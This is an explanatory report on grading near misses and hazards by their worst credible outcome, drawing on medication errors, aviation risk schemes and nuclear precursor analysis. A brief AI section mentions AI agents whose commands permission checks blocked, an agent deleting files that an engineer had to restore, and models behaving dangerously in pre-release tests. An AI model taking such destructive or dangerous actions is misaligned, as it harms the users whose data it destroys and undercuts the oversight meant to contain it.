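# Grading AI Hazards and Near Misses by Their Worst Credible Outcome

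## Why some events are graded by what could have happened

Hospitals, airlines and nuclear regulators record things that went wrong and grade many of them by seriousness. The simplest method is to grade them by the harm that followed. But many recorded events cause no harm, so graders often ask how bad the result could have been. Organisations use the answer to decide which events to investigate and which dangers to remove first. The same question arises for artificial intelligence, where people often discover a system's mistake before it harms anyone.

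*25 Sublingual Nitroglycerin, All at Once* (2018) describes a near miss in a hospital. A nursing student was preparing nitroglycerin, a chest pain drug that comes as tiny tablets in a tiny bottle. The label gave the strength as 0.4 mg and listed the count, 25 tablets, in a different spot. The student mistook the whole bottle for a single dose and poured all 25 tablets into a medicine cup. The supervisor training her quickly noticed the mistake, and the patient never got the overdose.

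The Patient Safety Authority's *Multidose Nitroglycerin Bottles Associated With 25-Fold Overdose Errors* (2024), a newsletter from the Pennsylvania body that collects reports of such errors, describes a patient who swallowed all 25 tablets in a nitroglycerin bottle. The patient's blood pressure dropped at once, and staff had to give drugs to raise it and move the patient to intensive care. Neither of the two cases in the newsletter ended in death, but a misread dose can kill. Manias (2012), in *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places*, discusses a nurse who read an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an antiseizure drug, as 8,000 mg. She collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines and did not ask anyone to check her calculation. The patient died within minutes of the infusion.

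The student's error caused no harm, but its potential harm ranges from intensive care to death, depending on whether the grader is told to consider the most likely accident or the worst realistic one.

### The basic terms

*Actual severity* is how bad the resulting harm was. *Potential severity* is how bad the harm would have been in a stated outcome that did not occur. For the caught nitroglycerin dose, the actual severity is zero, and the potential severity is how badly the grader judges a patient would be harmed by swallowing 25 tablets.

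A *hazard* is a condition or event that could lead to harm, whether or not harm has followed. The confusing bottle is still a hazard after the supervisor has put the tablets back. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) gives the example of a failed emergency power system at a nuclear plant, which has no effect on the plant until the main supply fails too.

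A *near miss*, which hospitals often prefer to call a "close call", is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Institute of Medicine's *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004), a chapter in an American report on patient safety, attributes the lack of harm to chance, prevention or mitigation. Writers disagree about events that reach the patient. Wu (2011), in *Near Miss with Bedside Medications*, counts them as close calls if no harm results, while Woodier (2023), in *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, classes them all as incidents. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Saves, System Improvements, and Safety-II* (2017) describes a nurse who was injecting 80 units of insulin instead of 8 and realised it because the plunger was taking longer than usual to push. Woodier's definition excludes that event, while Wu's includes it if the patient was unharmed. The wider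 definition suits grading better because, whether or not a near miss reaches the patient, the serious harm did not occur and someone has to estimate it.

A *barrier* is anything that can stop an event from becoming an accident, such as an alarm, a rule or a person. The Institute of Medicine uses a model from the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf that puts barriers in sequence. An initial failure creates a dangerous situation, the official defences fail to deal with it, and then an informal recovery, usually by a person, ends it. In the student's case, the failure was the misreading, the dangerous situation was a cup of 25 tablets, and the supervisor made the recovery. She was the *stopping barrier*, the barrier that ended the event before it caused harm. Official defences can miss a problem even when they are in place. In one of the Pennsylvania overdoses, the nurse had scanned the patient's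 wristband and the bottle before giving the patient everything in it.

Some barriers prevent harm only by luck. Wu describes a 77-year-old man who left an emergency department with syringes of a blood thinner and, by mistake, a syringe of atropine, a drug that speeds up the heart. When he tried to inject the atropine at home, it squirted over his stomach because the syringe had no needle. The manufacturer had left it off because staff normally push the drug into an intravenous line.

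### Reading a risk matrix

*Likelihood* is how probable or how frequent the grader expects a stated outcome to be. Many organisations combine it with severity in a *risk matrix*, a grid that turns a severity category and a likelihood category into one risk rating. They choose their own categories and labels. A small matrix for a hospital might look like this:

| Severity of the outcome | Rare | Occasional | Frequent |
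|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (extra monitoring) | Low | Low | Medium |
| Moderate (temporary harm) | Low | Medium | High |
| Major (intensive care or permanent harm) | Medium | High | Extreme |
| Death | High | Extreme | Extreme |

The grader chooses an outcome, which determines the row, and estimates how likely it is, which determines the column. The rating is in the cell where they meet. The estimate is for the likelihood of the outcome rather than the mistake. For example, nurses might misread a label every week, but a patient might end up in intensive care as a result only once in several years.

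Suppose a hospital grades the nitroglycerin error on the assumption that the patient could have ended up in intensive care, which falls in the "major" row. If the staff think such an outcome is occasional, because Pennsylvania has received several reports of it, the rating is high. The rating is also high if they assume a death and call it rare. If they graded by actual severity, no row would fit, because the patient did not suffer even minor harm. The hospital then ties a response to each rating, such as a full investigation of anything high or extreme.

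### What a grade is for

The most practical reason to grade events is that there are too many to investigate them all in depth. Pennsylvania's hospitals and other facilities reported 326,672 events in 2025, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2026). NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* records 855,535 events reported to England's national system in those three months, about 97% of them incidents. The Institute of Medicine estimates that near misses are 7 to 100 times as common as adverse events, which are events that harm a patient, and warns that near misses could overwhelm an organisation.

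Its remedy is to select a manageable number of events for *root cause analysis*, a structured inquiry into why an event happened. An event deserves this inquiry if it could have been fatal, but also if staff had thought it impossible, if the underlying problem must have slipped past many barriers for a long time, or if a recent fix should have prevented it. The Institute of Medicine worries that a hospital that lets actual harm direct its attention will spend heavily to stop one rare and well-publicised disaster from happening again.

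Grades can also determine what an organisation must report. The Institute of Medicine wanted near-miss reporting to be voluntary, with a legal duty only for "certain well-defined, near-catastrophic events". Under such a rule, someone must judge how close an event came to catastrophe. Pennsylvania's law requires reports of safety events regardless of severity, so the grade there matters mostly after a report arrives. The Patient Safety Authority's *Annual Report* describes Pennsylvania as the only American state with this requirement.

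Potential for harm can also help decide which problems to fix first. Wu suggests ranking events by frequency and potential for harm, roughly the two sides of the matrix, so a common near miss that could easily do great harm may come ahead of some events that did harm someone. The atropine case left the patient with only a wet stomach, but the hospital's safety committee still asked for an end time on orders for bedside drugs, for a nurse to supervise the packing of medicines at discharge, and for warning labels on injectable heart drugs.

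The last use is tracking risk when accidents are too rare for their number to show a trend. Damage to a reactor core is so uncommon that a yearly count would show almost nothing about whether nuclear plants are becoming safer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has therefore run an Accident Sequence Precursor Program since 1979. As Gnoni and Saleh explain, a precursor in this programme is an observed event or condition at a plant that could result in core damage when combined with further failures that the analysts postulate. The Commission uses precursors to follow the trend in core-damage risk across the industry. A hospital department is in a similar position on a smaller scale, since it may go years without a death from error but have near misses every month.

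Tracking of this kind works only if near misses and accidents have much the same causes, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Institute of Medicine cites railway research that found broadly the same pattern of causes for both. It also cites a hospital study in which medication near misses and harmful errors shared an underlying cause, a lack of knowledge about the drug. In that study, however, modest overdoses were more likely to end in harm than massive ones, because staff were more likely to give them. This matters for grading because an error with a terrible potential outcome may also be easy to spot, though the phenytoin death shows that such errors are not always caught.

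Woodier is more sceptical. After reviewing 233 articles and interviewing safety staff in healthcare, aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power, he found little evidence that learning from near misses had made any of these industries safer. He also found that nobody had validated the shared-cause assumption for the different types of healthcare event. If near misses and accidents don't share causes, fewer near misses may not mean that accidents are becoming less likely.

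### A claim about something that did not happen

Staff can check actual severity by examining the patient, but they can't directly observe potential severity because it concerns an event that never happened. Once the supervisor has taken the cup away, no blood test can show what 25 tablets would have done to that patient.

*Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients* (Ranchon, Salles and colleagues, 2011) reports 449 errors in 6,607 chemotherapy prescriptions over a year at a French teaching hospital. Staff caught 436 of the errors before the drugs reached a patient, and the other 13 injured nobody, so the year's total actual harm was zero.

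To estimate the potential harm, pharmacists first set aside the intercepted prescriptions they considered harmless. Two physicians then independently assessed each of the remaining 138, using the patient's history and a worksheet based on published cases. They concluded that the hospital had avoided between four and eight deaths. One prescription called for 592.5 mg of vinblastine, more than sixty times the correct dose of 9.48 mg.

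The range of four to eight deaths comes from differences between the physicians' estimates. In haematology both physicians estimated three deaths. In oncology one estimated one and the other three, and in pneumology one estimated none and the other two. The lower figures add up to four and the higher ones to eight. More data from the hospital would not have narrowed the gap, because the patients had not received the wrong doses. Ranchon and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians could only estimate the consequences, and did not consider what staff might have done if they had discovered an error straight after giving the drug, when quick treatment could have saved some of the patients.

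The Pennsylvania overdoses provide indirect evidence by showing what a full bottle of nitroglycerin has done to real people, and pharmacology narrows the range of possible outcomes further. But cases that end in intensive care are probably more likely to be reported than cases where the patient only felt faint. If so, the uncaught cases on file will look worse than the typical one. Evidence is also thinnest for the gravest outcomes, because anyone who sees one coming has a duty to prevent it. In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, researchers watched staff give drugs to patients, and an observer had to step in once. Judges later scored that case as potentially severe, but because the observer had stepped in, no one could find out whether they were right.

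### Why AI raises the question

AI systems already produce events of this type. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* compares systems that write directions for taking a medicine. Human reviewers picked out the faulty directions, and pharmacists then judged how much harm each could have done. An older version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, given ten examples, made about six times as many clinically severe errors as a system called MEDIC (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 19). In one case, Claude added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime. The reviewers had caught these errors, so the comparison of how dangerous the two systems are is based entirely on the pharmacists' estimates.

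Many other reported AI failures look similar. A permission check may refuse a command from an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or send messages. An engineer may restore files that an agent deleted, or testers may see a model behave dangerously before its release, in a situation they built to test it. Almost all of these have an actual severity at or near zero, so actual severity cannot separate a trivial slip from a narrow escape. Potential severity might, but it is harder to estimate here than in a pharmacy. A pharmacist can compare a caught insulin overdose with cases where patients received one, but there may be no uncaught case to compare with an agent's blocked command. A later version of the same system might also do more damage with the same opportunity.

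## Which outcome the grader is told to imagine

A grader could assume that the nitroglycerin error would lead to either intensive care or death, so organisations give graders a rule for choosing the outcome. The rules have similar names, such as "most credible" and "worst credible", but they can lead to very different grades for the same event.

### An aircraft that almost overran the runway

Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), a working group of airline safety specialists, illustrates the problem with a fictitious event in which an aircraft with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of the runway while landing. If the landing had gone worse, the aircraft might only have blown some tyres, or it might have overrun and killed a few people or everyone on board. The group also asks whether the grader should imagine the same landing with a bigger aircraft.

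The simplest rule is to grade an event by its *most probable outcome*. For this landing, that outcome is probably no deaths, which is also what happened.

The ARMS group's own rule is to grade an event by its *most credible accident outcome*. The grader assumes that the event became an accident and names the most likely accident. This excludes a harmless outcome, so the grade is probably based on the blown tyres or the few deaths.

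The *worst credible outcome* is the most severe result still realistic enough to plan for. The grader leaves out any outcome whose probability is below the *credibility threshold*, so the threshold determines whether the worst credible outcome is a few deaths or 110. The *worst conceivable outcome* is the most severe result anyone can describe, however improbable. A grader imagining it could add a fuel fire and a crowded building beyond the runway, and count more deaths than the aircraft had passengers.

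### The rules as mathematics

Let S be the number of deaths that could follow from the event. The grader doesn't know S, but can give each possible number a probability. Suppose, with invented odds, that a landing like this one has a 90% chance of killing nobody, a 9% chance of killing three people and a 1% chance of killing 110. The rules then pick out different features of the same distribution:

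| Rule | Formal statement | Deaths in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | The s with the highest P(S = s), called the mode | 0 |
| Most credible accident | The s with the highest P(S = s), given that an accident occurs | 3, if only fatal overruns count as accidents |
| Worst credible | The largest s for which P(S ≥ s) is at least e, the credibility threshold | 3 if e is 5%; 110 if e is 0.5% |
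| Worst conceivable | The largest s for which P(S ≥ s) is above zero | 110 |

The chance of at least three deaths is 10%, and the chance of at least 110 is 1%. The worst credible outcome is therefore three deaths if the threshold for credibility is above 1% and up to 10%, and 110 deaths if it is 1% or lower. Two graders who agree on all the odds can still differ by 107 deaths because they have different thresholds in mind, perhaps without having written either down.

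The formula uses "at least s" deaths because exact numbers would make the grade depend on how finely the grader divides the outcomes. Suppose the 1% chance of losing everyone is split into ten chances of 0.1% each, for 101 deaths, 102 and so on up to 110. With a threshold of 0.5%, none of the ten would count as credible, and the grade would drop to three deaths although the danger had not changed. With "at least", the worst credible outcome is 106 deaths, because the chances of 106 through 110 deaths add up to 0.5%.

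The most credible accident outcome depends on what counts as an accident. Suppose a third of the 90% is landings with blown tyres. If those landings count as accidents, the total probability of an accident is 40%, and three in four accidents involve only tyres. The most credible accident outcome is then damage with no deaths. If they don't count, it is three deaths.

A grader could also take the mean, which is 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 110 = 1.37 deaths. No single landing could have that result, but the mean is the only one of these figures that takes every outcome into account. About 80% of it comes from the 1% chance of losing everyone. If that chance were 2%, and the chance of a harmless landing one percentage point lower, the mean would rise to 2.47. The mean therefore depends heavily on the probability that the grader is least likely to know.

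All these figures also depend on the moment in the landing from which the grader starts imagining outcomes. Once the aircraft has stopped, the chance of any deaths is zero. A grader who starts at touchdown, with most of the runway still ahead, should assume a lower chance of deaths than one who starts when the aircraft is still moving fast with 100 metres left.

### How unlikely is too unlikely

Graders often have to work from a description of "credible" instead of a number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control (ATC). The May 2014 edition of the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* counts an effect as credible if one can reasonably expect the necessary conditions to occur together "within the operational lifetime of a typical ATC system". European guidance for air traffic services has also asked for the worst credible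 effect of a hazard.

The FAA warned its staff that a possible effect is not necessarily credible. It told them to judge credibility by looking at what had happened after similar changes, using statistics where they had them, and working out how many existing controls would have to fail in series before a catastrophe. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) still treats this as a separate step in the analysis, with a section on determining the credibility of a hazard's effects.

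An analyst can turn the 2014 definition into a rough number. If an air traffic system lasts 20 years and handles 10 million flight hours a year, one occurrence in its lifetime is a rate of one per 200 million flight hours. But another analyst might assume a longer life or a busier system, and so count a rarer effect as credible.

In the manual, the FAA told staff to determine severity before likelihood and independently of it. But staff had already used likelihood to decide which effects were credible enough to be given a severity. Whether an unlikely catastrophe was left out of the matrix or determined the row therefore depended on a judgment that the matrix didn't show.

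The manual asked staff to consider all the credible effects, not only the worst, and look for the one with the highest risk. The FAA gave this instruction because the worst credible effect is often very unlikely, and a milder effect may occur often enough to carry more risk.

### The European hybrid

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), which has applied since January 2021, sets out a common scheme for aviation authorities to grade occurrences by their "worst likely accident outcome" and by how close each came to it. The annex does not prescribe the worst-case rule with a fairly high threshold that this phrase suggests.

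The grader first decides which of ten types of accident the occurrence would most likely have become. The types include a mid-air collision, a runway collision, a fire, and an excursion, in which an aircraft leaves the runway without getting airborne. The grader then estimates the possible loss of life from the size of the aircraft and how close it was to populated or high-risk areas, such as a chemical plant. A table converts the type and the possible deaths into a letter, from E for minor injuries or damage, through I, M and S, to X for an extreme catastrophe. The letter A means there was no likelihood of an accident.

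The rule therefore combines two approaches. The grader takes the most likely type of accident, as in the ARMS group's rule, but the death toll is closer to a worst case. Severity depends on the type of accident, how many people such an aircraft could carry and where it was. The grader doesn't estimate how many people would probably have survived, and so doesn't need the distribution of deaths.

The most likely accident type for the near-overrun is an excursion. In the European Commission's table, the highest category for an excursion is 20 to 100 possible deaths, which scores S. The table has no row for the loss of all 110 passengers in an excursion, so the landing cannot score X, although a runway collision involving the same aircraft could. The Commission lists excursions among the "low-energy" types of accident, which may be why it capped them. For five other types, including mid-air collisions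 and fires, the table has no row for zero deaths.

The scheme pairs the letter with a number from 0 to 9 for the strength of the remaining barriers, and gives each pair a numerical value. With the same barriers, an S has half the value of an X, and an M, for 2 to 19 possible deaths, has a tenth of the value of an X. At a barrier score of 2, an S is red, for high risk, while an M is yellow. A grader who thought the overrun would have killed three people would choose M, while one who considered how many people could die in a full aircraft would choose S.

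The hybrid can also leave out a deadlier accident that was only slightly less likely. Suppose that if a technical fault had caused an accident, there was a 60% chance it would have damaged the aircraft on the ground and a 40% chance it would have started a fire in the air. The grader has to choose ground damage, which scores at most M. A fire on a large aircraft could score X, which is worth ten times as much, but the 40% chance of a fire doesn't affect the grade.

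### Plotting every effect

A grader can keep all the outcomes instead of choosing one, as the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (Order 8040.4C, 2023) does. The order is binding mainly on safety issues that affect more than one FAA office, and an office with a problem of its own can keep its existing method. The order is used to assess hazards, such as a runway where near-overruns recur, whereas the European scheme is used to grade single occurrences.

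The analysts list the hazard's possible effects and give each one a severity category and a likelihood per flight hour. They then plot each effect as a point on the matrix. If any point falls in the red region, the hazard is high risk. If none is red but at least one is yellow, it is medium risk, and otherwise it is low. If effect i has severity sᵢ and likelihood pᵢ, and M(sᵢ, pᵢ) is the matrix rating for that effect, the hazard's rating is the highest M(sᵢ, pᵢ).

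Suppose that near-overruns like the one in the example occur once every 2 million flight hours. That is five a year at 10 million flight hours a year, the figure the FAA uses for its conversions. With the invented odds, an overrun that kills three people occurs about once every two years, which is "remote" on the FAA's scale. One that kills 110 occurs once every 20 years, which is "extremely remote". The analysts plot both and don't have to decide whether the second is credible.

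In this case, the two points also fall in the same severity category. The FAA classes an effect as catastrophic if it kills three or more people, or if it destroys a crewed aircraft and kills at least one. Three deaths and 110 deaths therefore count as equally severe, and the rating depends on whichever is likelier. Graders with different thresholds no longer disagree, but only because the scale puts small and large disasters in the same category.

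The order still has a credibility threshold, but a very low one. Analysts can ignore any effect with a probability below 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹). The FAA gives no unit for this cut-off, but its likelihood table is per flight hour. If the cut-off is also per flight hour, then at 10 million flight hours a year, analysts can leave out an effect only if it is rarer than once in 10,000 years. For the near-overruns, they could leave out the loss of everyone on board only if it followed fewer than one in 50,000 of them.

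A threshold this low would make a worst credible rule almost useless, because nearly any catastrophe anyone could describe would set the event's severity. It is less of a problem here because each effect keeps its own likelihood. A catastrophe expected once in 5,000 years stays in the analysis, but at the bottom of the likelihood scale.

Such small probabilities are hard to estimate, and the FAA doesn't let analysts who rely largely on expert judgment put a likelihood below the "improbable" category, whose lower limit is 1 in 10 billion. Since that is ten times the cut-off, experts apparently can't dismiss an effect on their judgment alone. But if a hazard has led to near misses, in which an aircraft narrowly escaped an accident, analysts can base predictions for every level of severity on those events.

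Part of this approach predates 2023. In its previous order, 8040.4B of 2017, the FAA already asked staff to determine the severity of each outcome. But it limited effects to "credible" ones and left analysts to judge what was too improbable using their own office's guidance. Analysts also had to plot each hazard in a single box, and the order did not specify which outcome to use when there were several. The 2023 order replaced the word "credible" with a number and had analysts plot each hazard as a set of points.

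The 2017 order also warned that the worst credible outcome might not carry the highest risk. For example, a commercial aviation hazard might be expected to cause a catastrophe less than once in ten years, and injuries with substantial damage several times a year. The order's matrix rates the catastrophe as medium risk (yellow), unless a single failure or a common cause could bring it about, and the injuries as high risk (red). An analyst who plotted only the worst credible outcome would therefore rate the hazard medium instead of high.

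The rule that the worst cell decides also has weaknesses. Any number of yellow points makes a medium risk, so a hazard with one moderately worrying effect gets the same rating as one with four. Analysts can also lower a rating by splitting a hazard. A catastrophe with a likelihood of 2 in a billion is "extremely remote", but if they split it into four hazards, each a quarter as likely, all four are only "improbable". The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024) warns against unnecessary splitting for this reason. For effects close to a dividing line on the matrix, the FAA also advises analysts to consider adding the probabilities of all the more severe effects, as the worst credible formula does by using "at least s".

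The European and American approaches lead to different answers to the ARMS group's question about a bigger aircraft. The European Commission bases the possible loss of life on the aircraft in the occurrence, so the grader shouldn't imagine another one. FAA analysts assess the hazard in all the conditions where it might arise, which would include larger aircraft using the runway. Both answers seem right for their purpose, because a grade for one landing should describe that landing, while an airport deciding whether to improve the runway needs to know about everything that lands there. Even then, the airport should weight the bigger aircraft by how often it lands. If one near-overrun in ten involved 300 passengers and the odds of losing everyone were the same, the chance of 300 deaths would be 0.1%, which is credible at a threshold of 0.05% but not at 0.5%.

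### The case for each rule

The most probable outcome is the easiest to check, because common results leave the most records. Grading by it suits estimates of what a type of error usually does to people, but it is nearly useless for sorting near misses, because most of them would get the same grade. An event with a 51% chance of ending harmlessly and a 49% chance of killing 110 people would be graded as no harm, the same as a landing that was never in danger.

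The ARMS group's rule separates near misses better and doesn't require a credibility threshold. It also makes it harder to dismiss an event because it ended well. But it doesn't account for accidents rarer than the most likely one. If nine in ten fatal overruns killed three people and the tenth killed everyone, the grade would be the same as if all ten killed three. The European hybrid partly corrects this by using the aircraft's size. Its second step mostly involves looking things up, so graders have fewer chances to disagree, but their agreement still depends on choosing the same type of accident.

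The best argument for grading by the worst credible outcome is that rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm, as in the overrun example. An airline that graded only likely accidents could spend years reducing minor injuries and miss the fault that would eventually destroy an aircraft. Besides the unstated threshold, the method's main disadvantage is that it tends to put nearly every flight event in the top row, so severity does little to distinguish between events. An airliner carries many people at high speed, and a grader can usually find a realistic path from a fault in flight to a crash. Three deaths are enough for the FAA's top category, and in the 2014 manual a single death on board was enough.

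Likelihood can partly separate events that get the same severity grade, but it is harder to estimate than severity, and the matrix may leave little room for it. In the FAA's 2017 commercial matrix, a catastrophic outcome was red at every likelihood except the lowest, and it was never green. Grading by the worst conceivable outcome would put even more events in the top row, and graders with more imagination would give higher grades. That standard may help people list dangers at the start of an analysis, but it can't rank them. Nuclear regulators also used the word "credible" when they planned for a "maximum credible accident".

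The 2014 manual also kept near misses between aircraft out of the top category, "catastrophic", which it reserved for actual collisions. When two aircraft came too close, the FAA graded the event on four indicators: whether the aircraft had half the required separation or less, whether they were closing fast, whether the controller acted in time, and whether the pilot did. An event that failed all four was "hazardous", one that failed three was "major", and one that failed two or fewer was "minor". This spread near misses across the scale by how close they came to an accident, not by how bad the accident would have been. A near miss between two light aircraft would get the same severity as one between two full airliners if the four results were the same.

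## Counting the barriers that were left

Other aviation schemes, unlike the FAA's four indicators, combine how close an event came to an accident with how bad the accident would have been. The grader imagines an accident, then looks at the barriers that were left to prevent it.

### Event Risk Classification

The ARMS group named its method Event Risk Classification. Nisula (2010), in *How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology*, explains why the group thought airlines needed it. Airlines had been grading single events on ordinary risk matrices, which have a likelihood axis running up to "frequent". A single past event has no frequency, so graders had to estimate how often "something similar" would happen. If fuel spilled under an Airbus A310 before departure, it was unclear whether a spill under a Boeing 747, or at another airport, would count as similar. It was also unclear whether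 graders should estimate the likelihood of a spill, a fire or a fatal fire.

The group replaced this with "event-based risk", which is the risk, at the moment of the event, that it would escalate into an accident. The grader keeps the circumstances as they were, including the aircraft and the weather, and answers two questions:

1. If the event had become an accident, what would the most credible accident have been?
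2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

For the second question, the grader considers the number and robustness of the remaining barriers and ignores any that had already failed. *ARMS-Event Risk Classification* (Chakib, 2022) describes the four possible answers. "Effective" usually means several good barriers remained. "Limited" means the situation was abnormal and harder to manage but still had a considerable safety margin. "Minimal" means some barriers remained but together did little. "Not effective" means the accident happened, or only pure luck or exceptional skill prevented it.

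The two answers lead to a value on a four-by-four grid, shown here with rounded numbers:

| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The actual grid has slightly different numbers in some cells. The bottom row counts as one cell, and ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives a total of 13 different values. Each step up in severity multiplies the value by about five. From left to right, the value roughly doubles at the first step and rises about fivefold at each later step. A possible catastrophe with effective barriers (50) therefore ranks below a possible minor accident that only luck prevented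 (100).

The cells also have colours, and the airline investigates a red event immediately, investigates or assesses a yellow one further, and stores a green one as data. Nisula grades a large fuel spill under an A310 that was ready for pushback. He takes a fire under the aircraft as the most credible accident and rates it as major. There were few ignition sources nearby, the cabin would have kept a fire out for a while, and passengers could have used some of the exits. He rates these barriers as limited, which gives a value of 21 and a yellow grade.

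The value doesn't depend on how often fuel spills happen. An airline that has 50 in a year adds up 50 values, so frequency affects only the total. ICAO sees this total as a way to monitor whether an operation is becoming riskier.

### The European scheme as an algorithm

In the European scheme, the grader adds up fixed weights for the barriers instead of choosing one of four levels. The steps are:

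1. Look up the severity letter for the most likely type of accident and the possible deaths.
2. Identify the stopping barrier.
3. Decide which of the barriers after it remained.
4. Add the weight of the stopping barrier to the weights of those that remained.
5. Convert the sum into a score from 0 to 9.
6. Combine the letter and the score, and look up the colour and the numerical value.

The European Commission lists eight barriers in a fixed order:

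| Order | Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2 | Planning before the flight or other activity | 2 |
| 3 | Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4 | Situational awareness: someone notices the danger and acts | 2 |
| 5 | Warning systems that work and that people obey | 3 |
| 6 | Late recovery | 1 |
| 7 | Protections, including "providence" | 1 |
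| 8 | Low energy, only for ground damage, excursions and injuries | 1 |

Barriers that come before the stopping barrier add nothing to the sum, because they didn't prevent the accident. The grader marks each later barrier as remaining, failed or not applicable. If a barrier is marked remaining or failed, the grader also notes whether that status is known or assumed. Only remaining barriers count, and an assumed one counts as much as a known one.

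The barrier score b is W/2, rounded up, where W is the sum of the weights. A score of 0 means no barrier was left and the accident happened. For severity X, the numerical value is 10^(6 − b), so it runs from 1,000,000 at X0 to 0.001 at X9. The values for the less severe letters are fixed fractions of the X value, down to a thousandth for E.

### A near collision between two airliners

Suppose two airliners are on course to collide and more than 100 people could die, which makes the severity X. An onboard system warns the pilots, they follow its instructions, and the aircraft miss each other. The warning is the stopping barrier, with a weight of 3. Two barriers were left behind it, each with a weight of 1. One was late recovery, in which a pilot would have seen the other aircraft and swerved, and the other was protections. The weights add up to 5, which gives a score of 3. The event is an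 X3, which is yellow and has a value of 1,000.

If every barrier except luck had failed, the sum would be 1 and the score 1. The event would be an X1, which is red and has a value of 100,000. The potential accident is the same, but the value is a hundred times higher. The table shows how the grade changes with the stopping barrier if all the later barriers remained:

| What stopped the event | Sum of weights | Grade | Value |
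|---|---|---|---|
| A controller noticed the conflict early | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4, yellow | 100 |
| An onboard warning | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3, yellow | 1,000 |
| A pilot swerved at the last moment | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1, red | 100,000 |
| Luck | 1 | X1, red | 100,000 |

The last-moment swerve gets the same grade as luck because sums of 1 and 2 both convert to a score of 1. The yellow grade for the onboard warning also depends on a point for luck, which is counted under protections. If the grader decided that the aircraft would certainly have collided without the warning or a late swerve, that point would not count. The sum would fall to 4, and the event would become an X2, which is red and worth 10,000.

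These grades help authorities find the events that need a closer look. In *European Risk Classification Sheme*, a presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, Pelchen-Medwed (2023) suggests searching the red and upper yellow grades for serious incidents. She notes that the only barrier left in such incidents is sometimes luck.

The values are less useful for tracking total risk, because one event can dominate the sum. Fifty X3 events in a year total 50,000, and a single X1 would triple that to 150,000. If that event should have been graded X2, the total would be only 60,000. An analyst comparing two years therefore needs to know which events account for most of each total and how sure the graders were of those grades.

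Authorities may also have to combine grades from different schemes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has required national authorities to use European grades since January 2023, and includes a procedure for converting ARMS grades. The authority takes the barrier rating from the airline's ARMS grade but works out the severity letter from the category of occurrence and the aircraft's mass, so it does not use the airline's judgment of the most credible accident. The conversion also can't restore the details about barriers that were lost when the airline chose one of four levels.

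### Calculating the chance of core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the probability that each event in its precursor programme would lead to reactor core damage, given what had happened at the plant. Analysts use this outcome for every event, so they don't have to choose between outcomes as an aviation grader does.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. One is for an *initiating event*, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown or the loss of outside power. Analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

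CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the equipment failures that accompanied it)

Like event-based risk, this figure leaves out how often the initiating event happens, because it has already happened. The other calculation is for a *degraded condition*, in which equipment was broken or weakened but no initiating event occurred. Analysts calculate how much the condition raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

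ΔCDP = P(core damage during the period | degraded equipment) − P(core damage during the period | normal equipment)

Suppose a broken pump raises the core-damage rate by 1.2 in 10,000 per year. If the pump is out for a month, the ΔCDP is about 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). If it is out for six months, the ΔCDP is about six times as high. The European scheme has no term for how long a barrier was missing. When an initiating event and a degraded condition occur together, the NRC calculates both and uses the higher result.

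The NRC's programme page, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, gives three main thresholds. A degraded condition is a *precursor* if the probability assigned to it is at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The NRC calls an event an *important precursor* at 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and a *significant precursor* at 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), and includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. For initiating events, the lowest threshold can be higher, depending on how dangerous an unrecovered loss of feedwater or of the condenser that removes heat would be at that plant. This rule keeps routine shutdowns, in which all the safety equipment works, out of the count.

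The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from plants in 2024. The programme screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors. For a detailed analysis, staff adjust a risk model of the plant to match the event. They first estimate the probability assuming the crew makes no attempt to recover from the important failures, then consider what the crew could have repaired or done another way. A second analyst reviews the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

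One of the best-known cases is the Davis-Besse plant. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) describes how the operator found three leaking nozzles in the reactor vessel's head during an inspection in February 2002. Corrosion had also eaten into the head's carbon steel, which was normally 165 mm thick. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only a thin layer of stainless steel had kept the corrosion from going right through. The core was not damaged, so the actual severity by that measure was zero.

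The NRC calculated a ΔCDP of 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170, which is six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The figure also includes the effect of two problems the operator found on other dates. Debris could have clogged the emergency sump, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating water. If the head had given way, the plant would have needed the sump and pumps to keep the core cool. The barriers behind the steel layer were therefore weaker than they appeared when the operator found the corrosion. The final analysis is dated January 2005, almost three years after the inspection, so this method is too slow for deciding what to do on the day of an event.

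### Barriers that fail together

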